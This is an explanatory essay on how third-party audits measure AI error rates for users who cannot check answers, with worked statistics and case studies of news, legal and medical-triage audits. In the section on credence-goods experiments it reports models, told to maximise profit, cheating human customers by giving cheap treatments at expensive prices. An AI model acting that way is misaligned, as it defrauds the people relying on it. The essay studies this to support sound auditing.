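# Third-party auditing of AI systems for users who cannot verify outputs

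## What users cannot check and what an auditor is asked to do

A third-party audit of an AI system is a structured examination of the system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria, by a body that neither built nor bought the system. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains all get more rigorous third-party scrutiny than AI systems do. People ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check, such as whether a symptom is an emergency or what a court has held. An auditor could do part of that checking for them, and how much depends first on what they lack to do it themselves.

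A woman notices tightness in her chest at eleven at night and asks a medical chatbot whether it can wait until morning. The chatbot replies that it probably can and gives a paragraph of reasons. With medical knowledge, she could check the reply against her age, her history, the kind of tightness, and what doctors know about which combinations are dangerous. The ability to judge a claim from the evidence for it, without relying on someone else's word, is called direct epistemic access. She probably asked the chatbot because she lacks it.

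Failing that, she could go by the assistant's track record on questions like hers. But she has had perhaps a dozen earlier chats with it, mostly about other things, and she never learned how good the advice was. She could also consider what the maker stands to gain. A company that fears lawsuits might tune its assistant to send everyone to hospital, and a company that sells to insurers might tune it to discourage hospital visits. She can't tell from her screen which kind of company she is dealing with.

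She can still read the assistant's reasons, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people rate an AI advisor's responses more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on responses that were wrong. A system can produce a fluent explanation about as easily for a bad answer as for a good one, so a lay reader learns little from seeing one.

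People in this position are easier to observe in law than in medicine. For *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 accounts on Reddit, posted between January 2023 and January 2026, by people who had used an AI system on a legal problem of their own. Only 17.3% reported checking the advice independently against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In 30 of the 153 threads (19.6%), the user asked the Reddit community about the advice while the replies could still change what they did. These figures are rough, because some of the others may have checked without mentioning it and people who post on Reddit are not a random sample. Owens and colleagues explain that judging whether legal advice is correct takes legal expertise, and these people had turned to the chatbot because they lacked it. So they relied on what they could judge,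 such as whether the text read like a lawyer's, whether it was specific, whether two models agreed, and whether it reassured them.

Like chatbot users, clients of human lawyers can't judge the advice they get, but licensing, a code of ethics and the threat of a negligence claim largely protect them. Users of general-purpose chatbots have no comparable protection, and third-party auditing is one possible substitute.

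### Search, experience and credence goods

The economist Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. The usual examples are repairs and medical treatment. In an example from *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, brake shoes that a garage replaces too early work just as well as ones it replaces on time. Similarly, a toothache a month after a check-up doesn't prove that the dentist missed something. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*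 (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers still worry after the repair is done and paid for.

AI answers fall into all three classes. An answer about a pharmacy's opening hours is an experience good, because the user finds out whether it was right by going there. A user can run a program the AI wrote and see whether it crashes, but a security hole in it may stay hidden for years. A summary of a court's ruling is close to a search good for someone who can find and read the judgment, and a credence good for anyone else. The class therefore depends on both the question and the user. A cardiologist, for example, could assess the reply about chest tightness by reading it.

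For the woman who asked, the advice is a fairly pure credence good, because she can learn little about its quality from what happens next. If her symptoms carried a one-in-twenty chance of a heart attack, a careful doctor would have sent her in, yet careless advice to wait would still have turned out fine nineteen times in twenty. If the assistant had sent her to hospital and the doctors had found nothing, that would not make the trip a mistake. Even a heart attack at four in the morning would not quite prove that the advice to wait was bad, because some heart attacks follow symptoms that most doctors would have judged harmless, and by then knowing would be of little use to her.

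*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "credence" more loosely, in a sense that explains why auditing is possible. It defines a credence attribute as one that outsiders can identify only as a trend over repeated observations, or at great cost. Its example is bias. A user learns almost nothing about bias from one reply, but an organisation that collects thousands of replies can see the pattern. A health assistant's error rate (the share of its answers to a defined set of questions that are wrong by the audit's criteria) is also a credence attribute in this sense. An auditor can therefore judge the assistant's record on a thousand similar questions even if the woman cannot judge the single answer she received.

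Cihon and colleagues add a further category, Potemkin attributes, which outsiders cannot identify at all because the evidence exists only inside the company. One example is how extensively a developer tested a system before release. Asking the health assistant more questions will not show whether the company tested it on chest symptoms beforehand, or dropped a test on which it did badly.

Billing is a small example of what users cannot check. Providers often charge by the token, the word fragment in which a language model writes. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same word can split into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider bills for four, and the customer, who sees only the finished word, cannot know this, let alone prove it. Whether the bill is right is a separate question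 from whether the answer is right, but in both cases the provider sees the whole process and the user sees only the result. To establish such facts, an auditor needs access to the company's systems or records, or technical evidence that the company cannot fake.

### What happens when the expert is a machine

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put a language model into the standard laboratory version of a credence goods market. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. An expensive treatment cures both problems, and a cheap one cures only the small problem. A cure is worth 10 points to the customer, a failed treatment is worth nothing, and the customer pays either way. Customers who stay out of the market keep 1.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from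 Anthropic, played the experts and was instructed to maximise the expert's payoff. People played the customers for real money.

With no rules in force, the model gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged them 5 points, its price for the expensive one. The cheap treatment cured customers half the time, which was worth 5 points on average, so they could expect to end up with zero after the fee. Staying away was worth 1.6 points, but 44% of customers still went to the model. Versions of the model that had seen data from earlier games attracted 47% and 50%. Human experts attracted 66%, and customers had better reason to go to them, although about 30% of these experts planned to cheat at least one customer. A liability rule, under which experts had to cure the problem, raised participation to about 78% for both human and machine experts.

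Erlei also tried a rule that tied the bill to the treatment. In theory, customers can then recognise an honest expert by the prices, because an expert who earns the same profit margin on both treatments gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. The version of the model with data from human games set such prices, charging 4 and 8 points for treatments that cost 2 and 6. About 67% of customers approached it, similar to the share who approached human experts, but it gave all of them the cheap treatment, so the prices were not a reliable sign of honest treatment.

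In another experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to the model and choose its objective. When customers could see that objective, experts whose model aimed at the joint benefit of both sides outcompeted those whose model was selfish, and these markets did better than all-human markets. When the objective was hidden, the gain disappeared. This is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of an audit, but a large difference is that the experimenter guaranteed the disclosure. Erlei suspects that outside the laboratory, some regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures credible.

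The experiments don't measure how often real assistants cheat, because the model was instructed to be selfish. They also don't test whether users would learn from using an assistant over a long period. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) came closer to testing this, using a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to simulate both experts and customers for 16 rounds. The experts kept cheating unless their instructions gave them some concern for others, and letting customers recognise experts from one round to the next had small and inconsistent effects. Because the customers were simulated too, this is only mild evidence against the idea that the woman could find a trustworthy assistant by using several for a while.

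### Kinds of checking

People use "audit" for several activities that would give the woman different information. Brundage and colleagues reserve "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Running the health assistant on 1,000 questions about chest symptoms and counting the wrong replies is an evaluation. If the company announces that it did this and found 40 errors, confirming the announcement is verification. An audit may include both, and it requires a qualified party to examine the evidence systematically and reach a conclusion that outsiders can rely on about whether stated information is accurate or a standard has been met.

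Cihon and colleagues, adapting a definition from an international standard, define certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. One body may do the assessing and another may sign the certificate. Cihon and colleagues say a certificate can mislead if the system doesn't meet the criteria, or if it meets criteria that don't serve the purpose. For example, an assistant could be accurately certified as scoring very well on a multiple-choice medical exam and still miss the emergency in a frightened person's short message.

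In red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail, perhaps by describing a heart attack casually, as someone embarrassed to make a fuss might. If they find twelve dangerous replies, they have shown that those failures exist, and the developer can work on them. But because the testers were looking for failures, the count gives almost no idea how often an ordinary user gets a dangerous reply.

Who does the checking also matters. A developer that tests its own product performs a first-party check. A hospital group that tests the assistant before putting it on its website performs a second-party check, as a buyer. A third party is neither seller nor buyer. The woman may benefit from all three kinds of check, but the developer profits from a good result, and the hospital group tests for its own purposes and has no particular reason to publish. Third parties also have incentives, especially when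 the developer pays them.

### Auditing the answers and auditing the developer

An auditor can examine what the assistant tells people or how the company behind it behaves. Only an audit of the assistant's answers directly addresses the woman's question, because only it produces an error rate for questions about symptoms. An audit of the developer's safety practices covers Potemkin attributes, which no set of test questions can reveal: whether the company tests each update before release, follows up complaints about dangerous advice, and publishes all its results. These affect how far she can trust an error rate that depends on the company's cooperation or was measured six months ago.

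Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the organisation as a whole, because testing a component in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion about the risk. Their proposal covers unintended behaviour, including errors that harm the user, as well as deliberate misuse, theft of models and user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A company could therefore do well on most of the audit even if its assistant were mediocre at judging chest symptoms. The proposal also applies only to companies that develop the most capable models, and not to those that merely build products on top of them. Many health assistants could be such products. For these, Brundage and colleagues recommend further assessment in the setting where the product is used, and add that an audit of the product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

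In financial auditing, the "expectations gap" is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors take on. AI audits could be misunderstood in the same way. A user who sees the word "audited" beside a health assistant may well assume that its answers are right, but an audit of the company's security and governance could justify the label even if nobody had graded any of the answers.

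### From an audit to a decision to rely

Suppose an auditor examines the answers and publishes a good result. Six conditions must hold for that result to justify the woman staying in bed.

1. The test questions resemble what people like her ask, including the vague and badly spelled messages that they type late at night.
2. The grading is right. Someone has to decide what the correct reply to each question was, and doctors disagree about borderline cases.
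3. The result carries over to the product on her phone. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.
4. The auditee, the company under audit, was honest with the auditor. It did not supply a specially prepared version of the assistant or withhold records that mattered.
5. The result supports an inference to this one answer. An error rate of 4% across all symptom questions is compatible with a much higher rate for chest tightness in women of her age.
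6. The auditor deserves her trust, both in competence and in independence. She can no more repeat the audit than she could check the original answer, and philosophers disagree about how well anyone can choose between experts from that position.

The audit mostly depends on all six steps holding. If she gave each step a 90% chance of holding, and they failed independently, the chance that all six held would be about 53%. Independence is doubtful, since an auditor who lets the company choose the questions is probably lax elsewhere too. If a step fails, the assistant's answer may still be right and she may still be fine until morning, but the audit would no longer be a good reason to think so.

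## How an audit measures the error rate of AI answers

To measure how often the health assistant is wrong about chest symptoms, an auditor has to decide which questions count, draw a sample of them, put them to the assistant, write down the correct answer to each, grade the replies, compare the graders with each other, and report an error rate with its uncertainty. There are good statistical methods for the final step. The earlier steps depend more on judgement, and a different choice at any of them can change the result by more than the reported margin of error.

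### Choosing the questions and defining an error

The auditor starts by defining the population, the full set of questions that the error rate should describe. "Health questions" is too vague a definition, but "messages about chest symptoms that adults in Britain sent to this assistant in September" is usable. In principle, the auditor could draw 500 of those messages at random, but usually only the company has them, so outside auditors need a substitute.

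An audit can take its test questions from real search queries. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) did this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. They started with a long list of audience searches and kept the 30 questions that the largest number of participating broadcasters had covered.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used invented cases. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a risk. GPT-5.4 wrote a case for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned the 112 cases into messages from a patient or someone close to one. Claude was told to include every fact needed to judge the urgency, and the median message was 564 words long. The woman with the tight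 chest probably typed about fifteen words. The results describe how chatbots respond to people who explain their situation in unusual detail, so they may not apply to her.

A purely random sample also contains few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of messages about chest symptoms describe a real emergency, a random sample of 500 would include only about ten emergencies. The auditor could instead draw 250 emergencies and 250 other messages, then weight the results by how common each group is. If the assistant got 8% of the emergencies wrong and 4% of the rest, its overall error rate would be 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 4%, or about 4.1%. This average is correct, but the 8% figure would be more useful to the woman.

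The definition of an error can matter even more. The chatbots in the psychiatric test chose among routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. They picked the wrong level about 47% of the time, but 763 of the 786 wrong choices were too urgent. If an error means failing to recommend immediate assessment for an emergency, the rate was 5.5%. A person deciding whether to seek care cares mostly about the 5.5% rate, but the 47% rate also matters to staff in a crowded emergency department.

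### Collecting the answers

The auditor should ask each question in a new conversation, because earlier messages can influence a reply, and should record the date, the product and its settings. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Asking every question three times shows how much the answers vary, but the sample size of a 500-question audit is still 500, not 1,500.

Some answers will be missing, so the auditor needs a rule for counting them. Weilnhammer and colleagues could not complete six of their 1,680 trials because two of the chatbots were no longer available through the service they used. Five of the six were emergencies. The 5.5% above leaves those five out. Counting them as failures raises it to 6.7%, a large change for five answers.

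Refusals raise a similar problem. If an assistant declines 30% of questions and answers the rest correctly, its error rate is 30% if refusals count as errors and 0% if they are left out. In the broadcasters' test, only 17 of 3,113 questions were refused, so leaving those out made little difference. It could make a lot of difference for a health assistant, where "I can't judge this, please call a doctor" may be the best reply available. The auditor should decide how to count refusals before seeing any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose the rule that gives the more convenient number.

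### Reference answers and graders

A reference answer is the answer that the auditor treats as correct. An expert should write it before reading the assistant's reply, because a fluent reply can sway even an expert. Even so, experts disagree, and the disagreement affects the result. In the psychiatric test, 50 clinicians judged the urgency of the same cases. Two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used the clinicians' clear verdicts as reference answers, in place of the levels for which GPT-5.4 had written the cases, the chatbots missed 35 of 430 emergencies, or 8.1%. The chatbots' replies were the same ones that had produced the 5.5%. (Outright mistakes in the reference answers are a separate problem, and a worse one at the limit of what experts know.)

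The grader is the person or AI model that decides whether a tested answer is right. A careful audit has at least two graders judge some of the same answers, but the percentage on which they agree can be flattering. Two graders who each fault 5% of answers completely at random will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Statisticians therefore often report kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

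Kappa is 0 if graders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. If the two graders agreed on 95% of answers, kappa would be only 0.47. The clinicians' kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.50. Even a high kappa shows only that graders agree, and people with the same training can make the same mistake.

Auditors increasingly use AI models as graders because people are slow and expensive. In one part of their study, Weilnhammer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort free-text recommendations by urgency, three times each. It almost always gave the same verdict, with a kappa of 0.988. Two human coders, who did not know its verdicts, agreed with it about 82% of the time, which was about as often as they agreed with each other. The model was therefore roughly as good at this task as a person, but its consistency with itself was very weak evidence of how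 good it was.

Grader mistakes do not cancel out when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 2,000 answers wrong, a true rate of 5%. The grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly faults 5% of correct answers. It will catch 90 of the 100 wrong answers and also fault 95 of the 1,900 right ones. The observed error rate is 185 out of 2,000, or 9.25%, and more than half of the answers it marks as wrong are fine. An auditor who knows how the grader behaves can undo this:

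true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The auditor has to estimate the detection rate and false-alarm rate used in the formula, typically by having experts recheck a random subset of the grader's verdicts. Suppose they recheck 200 correct answers and find that the grader had faulted ten of them. That suggests a false-alarm rate of 5%, but a sample of 200 is compatible with anything from about 2.7% to 9%. With those two values, the formula gives a true error rate of about 7.5% or 0.3%, respectively. The auditor could narrow that range by rechecking more of the grader's verdicts, but not by grading another 10,000 answers with the same grader.

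### From a count to a range

If the grading is perfect and 25 of 500 answers are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 5%. The rate in the population could be somewhat higher or lower, because a different 500 questions would have given a different count. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n answers, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

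The interval contains every candidate true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. For 25 errors in 500 answers, it runs from about 3.4% to 7.3%. If auditors calculated such intervals for many random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

An audit that finds no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound, a result known as the rule of three. After 500 answers without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. To show that an assistant makes fewer than one error in 10,000 answers, an auditor needs about 30,000 answers without an error. At five minutes per answer, a doctor would need 2,500 hours to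 grade them, well over a working year. With one error, the auditor would need about 47,000 answers. The imperfect grader described above would also mark about 1,500 of 30,000 correct answers as wrong, and somebody would have to recheck them.

All of these calculations assume that the answers are independent, and test sets often violate that assumption. Suppose the auditor writes 25 scenarios about chest symptoms and makes 20 variants of each by changing the patient's age, the spelling or the time of day. That gives 500 questions, but if the assistant misunderstands a scenario it will probably fail many of the variants, so 25 wrong answers might come from only two misunderstandings. A standard adjustment divides the number of questions by

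1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 if they behave like unrelated questions to 1 if the assistant gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 questions carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The interval around 5% then stretches from about 1.5% to 15%. The variants do show whether wording matters, which is worth knowing, but they say little about scenarios that nobody wrote.

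In the psychiatric test, researchers put 28 emergency cases to 15 chatbots and collected 415 answers, 23 of which missed the emergency. Treating the answers as independent would give an interval of about 3.7% to 8.2% for the miss rate. Weilnhammer and colleagues allowed for the clustering of answers by case and by chatbot, and reported 1.8% to 15.9%. An auditor who ignored the clustering would have wrongly ruled out a miss rate of 12%.

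### The broadcasters' test of news answers

The news study by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of the answers that ordinary users get. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They graded 3,062 answers, and the main results come from the 2,709 that answered 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The rest answered local questions that some broadcasters added.

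The graders were 271 journalists at the participating broadcasters. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it gave enough context, and whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. The options for each criterion were no issues, some issues, significant issues or don't know. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead the reader. DW (2025), one of the participants, reported that journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer and used their own expertise and professional sourcing, which suggests they had no common set of reference answers.

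In the audit, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. In late May 2025, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Gemini also answered a BBC question by stating that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, when the new law banned selling and supplying them. Most readers would catch the mistake about the pope, but probably not the one about vapes.

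The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45% in its headline. That seems to me to overstate the data, because the sourcing figure includes answers that gave no direct link, and such answers can still be accurate.

For a user who wants to know whether an answer is true, the 20% figure is more relevant. The 45% is also an average over four products, so it may not describe the one a given user relies on. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. The rates of accuracy issues were similar across all four, between 18% and 22%.

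If the 2,709 answers were independent, the margin of error on the 45% would be about 2 percentage points. But the answers came from only 30 questions, with about 90 answers to each, and some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same question would widen the margin to about 6 points. The organisers also had to choose the questions well in advance, so the set contained fewer fast-moving stories, on which assistants do badly. The rate for breaking news may be higher.

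Differences between graders are harder to quantify. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers to the shared questions, so chance alone would usually keep its result within about 9 points of the average. Languages and websites differ, and the journalists may differ in strictness, as the BBC and EBU acknowledge. Their methods appendix gives no figure for agreement between graders, so readers cannot tell how much strictness contributed to the range. Project teams rechecked every significant issue that a journalist flagged, which would have removed some false alarms, but the appendix describes no similar check for errors that the journalists missed.

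The broadcasters count as a third party, but they had a stake in the result. AI assistants compete with them for audiences, and the broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their content. In the press release announcing the results, the EBU said that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between ChatGPT and Gemini, but a journalist who dislikes AI answers in general can still mark all of them harshly. A simple check would have been to mix in some unlabelled answers written by journalists. If graders had found significant issues in 20% of those, readers could have compared the 45% for AI answers with that figure rather than with zero. Possible bias doesn't account for the answers about the pope, and journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant has distorted their own reporting.

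An earlier BBC study allows a limited comparison over time. Of the 362 answers the BBC received in December 2024, 51% had a significant issue, compared with 37% of the 237 it received in the 2025 round. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, which came even though the 2025 round used free rather than paid versions of three of the four assistants. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

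The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. It was still citing the 45% in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). NPR, the American participant, has since run a separate test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). The questions were of a different kind, so this result does not update the 45%, but the test did compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use, which the larger study did not.

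### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research tools are a useful case because vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) describes itself as the first systematic assessment of such tools on real-world research tasks. Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal queries and preregistered them, which means they put the set on record before the test so that they could not quietly drop questions later. They ran the queries on tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Westlaw, and on GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand.

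"Hallucination-Free?", an audit of AI legal research tools, counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. The second criterion is important for lay users because they can search for a case to check that it exists, but must read and understand the judgment to recognise that it doesn't support the claim. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. The remaining 58% of its responses were not necessarily all hallucinations, since a tool can also fail by not answering. With about 200 queries, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 49%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between the result and the marketing claim. These results are for 2024 products and are weak evidence about what the same vendors sell now.

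The newest independent test of legal research tools appears to be Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025. Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Large law firms helped develop the questions, according to *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025). Graders scored each response on whether it was accurate, whether valid legal sources supported it, and whether it was clear enough to send to a client. Accuracy made up half the total score, and a response with any incorrect element did not count as accurate.

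Vals AI also had lawyers answer the same questions, a human comparison that the broadcasters' study lacked. The lawyers averaged 71% on accuracy, and the four AI products scored between 79% and 81%, according to press coverage republished by Xira. With 200 questions, the confidence interval around 80% runs from about 74% to 85%, so the test cannot rank the four products. The nine-point gap between the products and the lawyers is close to the smallest that a test of this size can detect, although giving both the same questions makes it easier to detect. ChatGPT did as well as the specialised tools, which is mildly encouraging for someone with a legal problem of their own. But the questions were the kind that lawyers meet in private practice, and a tenant describing an eviction notice in her own words would probably leave out facts that a lawyer would include.

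The products that Magesh and colleagues tested are missing from this comparison. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were absent, and Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published* adds that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. If vendors can see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the typical product performs. For customers of the absent vendors, the 2024 error rates are out of date and the 2025 report does not cover the product they use.

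## Whether the result holds for the product people use

Even a carefully graded test can mislead the woman with the tight chest if its questions are unlike anything she would type, or if the auditor tested a different system from the one on her phone. Both problems came up in a 2026 dispute about OpenAI's health assistant.

### The ChatGPT Health dispute

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature inside its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested it from 9 to 11 January. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), reported that the feature recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies.

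The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of these 60 cases, for 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient passed on a remark such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. Three physicians had set the right answer for each case: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. For half of the cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

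The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, those where the emergency department was the single right answer, and these four describe just two patients. One has an asthma attack that repeated use of an inhaler has not stopped, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Each case was run in 16 variants, giving 64 responses, and 33 of them recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. The figure therefore mostly reflects how the product handled one asthma patient, and it is nearly worthless as a rate for emergencies in general.

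A referee raised this before publication, according to the study's peer review file. By then the researchers had also tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the 64 would lower the miss rate to 17%, but that figure depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers picked. The referee also observed that the variants barely changed the answers, so the team had not really tested the product 960 times. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), mentioned the success with clear-cut emergencies but still said that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

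An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of the ChatGPT Health test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", and the company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In the prompt, which is in the study's supplement, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A referee had suggested letting it answer freely and sorting the replies afterwards. The researchers kept the four-letter format, which makes scoring reproducible, and tried no other prompt. They also argued that a complete, well-organised description makes the test easier than real life.

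*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format matters. The first version, from March 2026, attributed the triage failures to the format and not the models. It used 17 new scenarios, one of them an asthma attack. When three of the five models had to pick a letter for the asthma case, they chose the emergency department in 10 of 75 runs. When they could answer in their own words, they recommended it in all 75. The other two models were right every time in both formats.

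The revised version added an experiment with the Mount Sinai team's own 60 cases, and there the advantage of free answers disappeared. Across all 60, six models scored 82% with the original prompt. With the cases rewritten in a patient's words, they scored 79% when they answered freely and 84% when they had to give a single letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore dropped their general claim that natural interaction rescues performance. On the four emergency cases, the number of under-triaged responses was:

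| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
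| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

(Where a cell has two numbers, the two AI graders disagreed.)

The 50% consists entirely of advice to see a doctor the same day, which the graders coded as "within 24 to 48 hours", so it doesn't clearly confirm the 52%. Many of these replies also told the patient to check something, such as blood glucose, and to go to the emergency department if it was high. A physician who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. That is one physician's opinion against that of three. The patient's situation also matters, because at eleven at night "get seen today" could mean leaving now or waiting for a clinic to open.

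The two papers are more compatible than they first appear. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that in January 2026, ChatGPT Health nearly always told one asthma patient to see a doctor within a day or two when it was forced to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the format can move the miss rate of other models between 17% and 50%. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested models through the API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model directly. They also ran only one of the 16 variants, and ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four cases on that variant. Their results therefore can't establish that the format caused the product's failures. Neither team measured how often the product gives bad advice to people with emergencies.

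One of the Mount Sinai findings probably doesn't depend much on the letters. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user is suicidal. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when the message also included normal lab results. An API test would have missed this because the banner is part of the product, not the model.

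A later benchmark of respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk cases in 4 of 50 responses (8%). If the responses were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 19%. The 8% rate is much lower than 52%, but the cases and the product were different, so it doesn't establish how ChatGPT Health would perform now.

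### When members of the public ask the questions

Both teams wrote the patient's side of the exchange themselves. An Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when ordinary people write it. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain a description of a medical situation and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

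When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and some did not take up a correct suggestion from the model. Two people sent similar messages about symptoms of a brain bleed, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

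An auditor who had tested only the models would have missed most of this. The drop in performance supports Mount Sinai's argument that tidy case descriptions make the product look better than it is. However, the models in the trial dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

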